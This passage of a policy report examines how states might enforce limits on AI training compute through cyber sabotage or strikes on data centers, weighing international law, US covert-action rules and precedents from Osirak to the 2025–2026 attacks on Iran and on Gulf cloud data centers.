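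The experts broadly agreed that a state violates another's sovereignty if its cyber operation causes physical damage there. Most said the same of an operation that makes equipment stop working. They couldn't agree about one that only slows a computer or alters its data, as some sabotage of a training run might. Governments disagree even more. France said in 2019 that any unauthorized entry into its systems may breach its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that current law contained no separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations.

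Intervention is illegal if it coerces a state over something the state has a right to decide for itself. Some governments, including Australia's, count an action as coercive if it deprives a state of control over such a matter. Sabotage of a national AI program could meet that test. But a state that has accepted a treaty limit on training has given up the right to decide whether to exceed it, so it would have a weaker complaint than a state that never joined the treaty.

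The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons to decide whether it is a use of force. The factors include how severe, immediate and direct the harm was. The manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machinery, but only some considered it an armed attack, the more serious category that gives the victim a right of self-defense.

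Whether sabotage can be a lawful countermeasure depends on these distinctions, because countermeasures may not involve force and must respond to an earlier wrongful act by the target state. The table shows how the arguments might apply to an AI project.

| Effect of the sabotage | Violates sovereignty? | Use of force? | Possible countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training slows or fails, but nothing breaks | Disputed | Probably not | Yes, against a state that broke its obligations |
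| Chips stop working permanently | Yes, in most experts' view | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Machinery breaks or a building burns | Yes | Probably | No, if it counts as force |
| People die | Yes | Almost certainly | No |

Secrecy also conflicts with the duty to announce countermeasures in advance. Britain rejects a strict version of this duty. Its attorney general argued in 2018 that the law can't require a state to expose sensitive capabilities by giving notice. Other governments might accept secrecy about an operation's details but still expect a general warning.

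Enforcers might plead necessity for sabotage against a state outside the treaty, since this defense doesn't require that the state has broken any obligation. Necessity can excuse an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if it doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would say that no danger could be graver. Enforcers would find it much harder to show that the danger was imminent when a training run had just passed 10^24 FLOP, or that sabotage was the only way to prevent it.

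Attackers could also try to stay below every legal threshold by carrying out many small acts. *From Compute to Coercion*, which examines the harmful use of AI in such operations, argues that their cumulative effects can restrict a state's choices even if no single act clearly crosses a threshold. It finds that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* helps to classify individual acts but does not fully address their combined effect. The paper also opposes relabeling these acts as force just to close this gap, since that would widen the grounds for a violent response.

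The law may matter less in practice than these disputes suggest. In *Cyber legalism*, Kello (2021) observes that Western leaders have repeatedly condemned foreign cyber operations without solving what he calls a "glaring punishment problem". A state planning sabotage could reasonably expect a protest rather than punishment, but it couldn't safely assume the same tolerance if it attacked a project its rival considered vital.

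### American rules on covert action

American law defines a covert action as one meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role becoming apparent or publicly acknowledged. The president must approve it in a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first and sign the finding within 48 hours. A finding can't authorize anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute, but the law doesn't mention international law.

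The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. Neither the committees nor the leaders can veto the operation, though Congress can refuse to fund it.

The armed forces can often avoid this procedure. The rules on covert action exempt traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress declared that secret military cyber operations generally fall under that exemption. The Pentagon has to notify the congressional defense committees of the more sensitive operations within 48 hours afterward. This makes a quick response easier, but officers could begin sabotaging a nuclear power's AI project before anyone in Congress had heard of the plan.

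Secrecy is also hard to enforce within a government. After Sanger described Olympic Games in 2012, the Justice Department investigated the leak. James Cartwright, a retired general who had been the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his conversations with reporters. Obama pardoned him three months later.

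## Open attacks on data centers and the risk of war

If sabotage fails, or the target finds and shuts out the intruders, enforcers can still destroy the data centers openly. The threat of bombing also makes sabotage more effective as pressure, because it gives the target government a reason to negotiate as soon as it discovers the first intrusion. If the government expected nothing worse than failed training runs, it could improve its security and continue.

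Most people who propose such a threat hope nobody will have to carry it out. The MIRI draft treats military action as a last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. After an open attack, the target's leaders can't pretend nothing happened. The attack would probably kill people, and the attacker couldn't undo the damage if the suspicion behind it proved wrong.

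### The CNAS report on stopping China

In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS publicly discussed attacks of this kind on China in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The paper considers how the United States and China might compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans on a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, makes nine recommendations. One is that officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse how and when the United States might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants the US government to track the inputs to AGI, discuss the subject with China, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

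The headlines were mostly about bombing, which the report discusses. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its observation that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes considers strikes both before and after China has AGI, but he calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He proposes preparing for the decision, and an exercise might well persuade officials to reject a strike.

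An exercise's outcome could depend on what the players believed beforehand. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a race to AGI, participants who worried most about falling behind China favored hindering its progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had.

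William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, responded that bombing data centers over what China might later do with them would be extremely reckless. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), accused the report of using a technology that doesn't yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten America's existence because the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent.

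Stokes himself expects that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, and that its arrival might be gradual and hard to observe. A president could therefore start a war over a breakthrough that hadn't happened, or that mattered less than it seemed. Stokes's aim also differs from a compute treaty's, because the United States would keep developing AGI while stopping China from doing so. Chinese leaders would have trouble telling a strike that enforced a common limit from one that protected an American lead, unless the United States had verifiably stopped its own large training runs.

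### Osirak, Syria and the decision not to bomb China

The closest precedents are preventive strikes on nuclear programs, in which a state attacks to stop a danger that may still be years away. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Israel had already pressed France to stop the project, and in 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli, had blown up reactor parts in a French port.

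The raid destroyed the reactor but probably increased Iraq's determination to get a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq had no dedicated weapons program before the attack. Afterward it secretly started one based on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than making plutonium. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005), cites figures showing that the program grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000. Unlike the reactor, which international inspectors and French engineers had watched, the new program had no outside observers.

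The raid did not end Iraq's effort to build a bomb, which stopped only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. A government that lost a large, visible data center could similarly move its AI project to several hidden clusters of about 1,000 chips. Defenders of the raid can reply that without it, Iraq might have pursued both routes to a bomb, and nobody can rule that out.

Israel had a better result in Syria, where in 2007 it destroyed a reactor that the Syrians were building with North Korean help. Syria is not known to have built another. It depended on foreign expertise, and civil war broke out four years later. This suggests that a strike causes the longest delay when the target can't replace what it lost. A country that imported all its chips might need years to recover if an embargo was already in place. China makes its own chips, so it could start rebuilding at once.

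The United States considered a strike on China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963, President John F. Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might cooperate against the program, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year argued that bombing would delay the program by only a few years, that American intelligence might not know of every site, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

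China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike might have focused on the wrong plant. The United States went on to deter a nuclear-armed China for decades. People who fear losing control of superintelligence would object that no threat of retaliation could deter a superintelligence. If they are right, the State Department's most reassuring argument fails for AI, but its doubts about the reliability of intelligence and how long a strike would delay a program still apply.

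### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses, commanders and scientists on June 13, 2025. On June 22, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. The fighting stopped on June 24. The two governments counted more than 1,000 people killed in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

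Estimates of the delay to Iran's program varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In July, the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. These figures partly measure different things, because a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds a whole industry.

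Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the uranium was. A strike on a data center would leave a similar problem if the developer had copied its model elsewhere.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, American and Iranian negotiators had agreed in Geneva two days earlier to keep talking. The new strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump described regime change as a goal. They came only eight months after the first attack, so nobody can tell whether that attack would have delayed Iran for two years. The Center for International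 Policy, which opposed the war, warns that the war may make Iran more determined to get a nuclear deterrent. The attacks have also destroyed much of what Iran would need to build one.

### What the Iranian sequence shows about going step by step

Iran is the only country in this record to have faced almost every step on the ladder.

| Step | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UN and American sanctions | From 2006 | Iran kept adding centrifuges, then negotiated |
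| Stuxnet | 2009–2010 | A delay of somewhere between a few weeks and two years |
| Nuclear agreement | 2015 | Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and admitted inspectors |
| Renewed American sanctions | 2018 | Iran began to exceed the limits a year later |
| Explosion at Natanz | 2021 | Iran began enriching to 60 percent |
| Air strikes | June 2025 | A delay of months to two years, and much less inspection |
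| Return of UN sanctions | September 2025 | Russia and China refused to recognize them |
| Second attack | February 2026 | A wider war, including attacks on data centers in the Gulf |

Iran's opponents acted without a single plan or a steady order of escalation. They used sabotage while sanctions were still tightening and bombed Iran before the UN sanctions had returned. The 2015 agreement, which required an American concession as well as sanctions, brought the largest reduction in Iran's nuclear program that inspectors could verify.

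By 2025, Iran's leaders had good reason to believe that Israel would use force. They still didn't give up enrichment, perhaps because they doubted that this would make them safe. The United States had already abandoned an agreement that Iran was keeping. Both later attacks also interrupted diplomacy, and the one Israel launched in June 2025 came two days before another round of talks was due. Other governments may conclude that neither compliance nor negotiation will protect them, which would make a graduated threat much less useful.

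The record can also be read more favorably, because Iran still had no nuclear weapon when the second attack began, 19 years after the first UN sanctions. Pressure probably explains part of that delay. But the American director of national intelligence testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, so part of the delay was apparently Iran's own choice. Enforcers of a compute limit would rarely have 19 years. If they had only months, they would need to know beforehand which steps to combine and which concession would end the pressure.

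### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the second attack, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centers. Drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

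AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers meant to keep services running if one group fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked two of the three UAE zones offline. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that the strikes disrupted businesses, financial institutions and government bodies. Some of the damage came from water used to fight the fires.

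CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written in the early weeks of the war, described the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive, but the damage later proved more serious. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Early reports can therefore understate damage as well as overstate it, which matters to an enforcer deciding whether to strike again.

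The attacks spread beyond Amazon. CSIS reports that a March 11 attack on a data center in Tehran connected with Bank Sepah interrupted salary payments to Iranian forces. The same day, an outlet tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran planned to attack, including facilities of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point.

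These events show that a country with fairly cheap drones can disable data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) finds that stronger buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated drone attacks. But Amazon's experience in the UAE and Bahrain is a poor guide to how an attack on an illegal AI project would go, because the Gulf sites provided ordinary cloud services in small countries near Iran. Large training sites deep inside China or the United States would be much harder to reach, and stronger air forces would defend them.

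Customers can also lose a data center without losing their data. Most AWS customers resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI developer could do the same with a finished model or a recent copy of an unfinished one, though it would need other chips to continue training. Replacing the hardware takes longer. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon still offered no date for recovery after six months and that the UAE was considering underground data centers. If owners build underground, as Iran did with its enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, one attack may make the next more difficult.

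### The ban on force and the limits of self-defense

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The two recognized exceptions are authorization by the Security Council and, under Article 51, self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept that a state can defend itself against an imminent attack. The traditional test, from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

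A training run would almost never meet this test. It isn't an armed attack, and a model that might become dangerous later leaves time for deliberation. If developers lost control of their AI, the harm might not be an attack by any state. In 2004, a UN panel of senior officials advised states to bring non-imminent threats to the Security Council. The Council could authorize a strike on a violator of compute controls, but any permanent member would veto a strike on itself.

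Some lawyers interpret imminence more flexibly. In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British government, proposed that a state should also consider the probability and scale of an attack, and whether the state would have another chance to prevent it. Enforcers could argue that superintelligence would cause enormous harm and that they could do nothing once it existed. As with a plea of necessity, their case would be weaker against a run just over the draft's limit, because they would probably have later chances to act. Even the flexible test assumes that someone is planning an attack.

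Israel claimed self-defense after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. On June 19, 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and recognized Iraq's right to compensation. The resolution also called the raid a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections, since Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspectors. But the Council imposed no sanctions on Israel.

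Governments have since become less willing to condemn such attacks. The Center for International Policy argues that the 2026 attack on Iran was plainly illegal because the Council had not authorized it and Iran was not attacking anyone. Yet Britain, France and Germany urged Iran to negotiate and avoided calling the attack unlawful, while Australia's prime minister supported it. A state that bombed a data center might expect a similarly mild reaction from its allies. Their silence would not make the attack legal, and other powers could cite the same precedent against them.

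Separate rules govern what an attacker may hit once fighting begins. A data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. UNIDIR notes that one center may serve both soldiers and civilians, and that no public information shows whether the Gulf sites were supporting military operations. Iran claimed that the Bahrain site was. This rule is a problem for a compute regime because a dangerous experiment at a private laboratory might contribute nothing to military action. To strike the laboratory lawfully, an attacker would need to show that it had a military use, not just that it posed a risk to humanity.

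Even when a target is lawful, the law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Many lawyers count harm to people who lose medical or banking services. The treaty text published by If Anyone Builds It asks members to limit such harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than existing law, which forbids an attack that would do excessive harm even if the mission requires it. A treaty could reduce the risk to civilians by requiring members to keep large training clusters separate from data centers that serve hospitals and banks.

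### Whether a treaty can authorize attacks in advance

A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, as Mali did with France in 2013. Article XII of the MIRI draft depends on the more doubtful assumption that a state's consent in a treaty would still be valid years later if its government objected to the attack.

States have given similar consent in a few treaties. The African Union's founding charter lets the union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, its security council threatened to use this power when it approved 5,000 troops for Burundi. Burundi's government refused to admit them, and African leaders backed down the next month. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to take action to preserve the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in July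 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops are still on the island.

The two cases show opposite dangers. Written consent may do little to help enforcers against a government that resists, or one enforcer may use that consent for a much larger purpose. Article XII forbids permanent occupation and regime change, but this may not prevent such misuse, since Turkey had also promised to respect the independence of Cyprus.

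Critics can cite Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which Charter obligations override those in other treaties. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't agree to set aside. The standard example is the ban on aggression. Supporters of advance consent reply that force used with a state's permission isn't aggression, so there is no conflict. Their argument is plausible while the permission lasts, but much weaker if the state has publicly withdrawn its consent or left the treaty. Article XII would probably strengthen an attacker's legal case against a member, but it wouldn't settle it.

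States outside the treaty haven't consented to it, and members can't remove those states' protection under the UN Charter by agreeing among themselves. The treaty therefore relies on self-defense. Its text declares that superintelligence developed "anywhere on earth" would threaten every member, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. If most countries joined, their shared judgment could gradually influence how others understood self-defense, but it wouldn't bind non-members.

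The Center for International Policy's objection to the war on Iran also applies to attacks on data centers. If a state may attack because it alone judges that another is developing a dangerous capability, there is no obvious limit to the attacks this could justify. The MIRI draft's threshold, evidence requirement and later review only partly restrict this power. Requiring independent inspectors to confirm a violation first would address more of the objection, but it would take time that enforcers might not have.

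### Weak targets and nuclear-armed ones

Israel could bomb Osirak without much fear that Iraq would destroy an Israeli city in return. If the target has nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear retaliation can outweigh the benefit of a strike even when retaliation is very unlikely. In the earlier example, a strike with a 60 percent chance of success averted 60 units of harm on average. Suppose a nuclear war would do the enforcer 20,000 units of harm. A 0.3 percent chance of the strike leading to one would cancel the entire benefit.

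People who think superintelligence could be as bad as nuclear war will reach a different answer. If a finished project had a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, a strike with a 60 percent chance of stopping it for good would lower the risk by six percentage points, so the enforcer could accept almost a 6 percent risk of nuclear war. But past strikes have mostly caused delays. If the target rebuilt and the eventual danger fell only from 10 percent to 8, a strike that carried more than a 2 percent risk of nuclear war would make things worse. Someone who expects human extinction would tolerate more risk, but would still need to believe that the strike would do more than postpone the danger.

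Nuclear weapons haven't prevented every attack on the states that have them. Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991, and Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. These cases offer some reassurance that a small conventional strike wouldn't provoke a nuclear response, but neither attacker was trying to end a project that the target's leaders expected to decide their country's future.

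The Soviet Union came closer to such an attack in 1969. After border clashes with China, which then had only a small nuclear force, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites and asked how the United States would react. China agreed to talks that autumn, so the threat may have worked. But Chinese leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing and put their forces on alert, which increased the danger of an accidental war.

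China had at least 600 nuclear warheads by early 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the United States had several thousand. A threat to bomb a large training site in either country would be hard to believe except in desperate circumstances. The threat is much more believable against a small state without nuclear-armed allies, but an embargo, sanctions or seizure would also be more likely to succeed against such a state before an attack was needed.

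### How a limited strike could become a general war

An air force attacking a well-defended data center deep inside a large country would probably have to suppress air defenses first, as Israel did in Iran. The country's leaders would see their radars and command posts under attack before they knew that the aim was to destroy chips. They might take this for an attempt to disarm them and use their weapons before losing them.

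A strike can also lead to further strikes. If the first one destroyed only part of the project, the attacker would have to accept the failure or strike again. Iran's attackers bombed it again after eight months, and by then their goals included removing its government. Leaders who think they are fighting for survival have much less reason to limit their response.

Retaliation can bring in countries that took no part in the original attack. Iran hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and UNIDIR warns that countries at war might attack sites in neutral states because cloud computing spreads military work across borders. CSIS recommends in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that Washington treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the United States, and answer the first one with "decisive force". This policy might discourage attacks like Iran's, but it could also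 turn a strike on one American-owned cluster in Malaysia into a war with the United States, even if the attacker was enforcing a limit on AI compute.

Governments can sometimes show that they want to stop a conflict from escalating. Iran gave warning before it fired at the American base in Qatar in June 2025, nobody there died, and a ceasefire followed the next day. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Enforcers could also warn a data center's owner before a strike, which would give the staff time to leave. Nobody could move thousands of heavy machines in a few hours, but the developer might use the time to send a copy of its model elsewhere.
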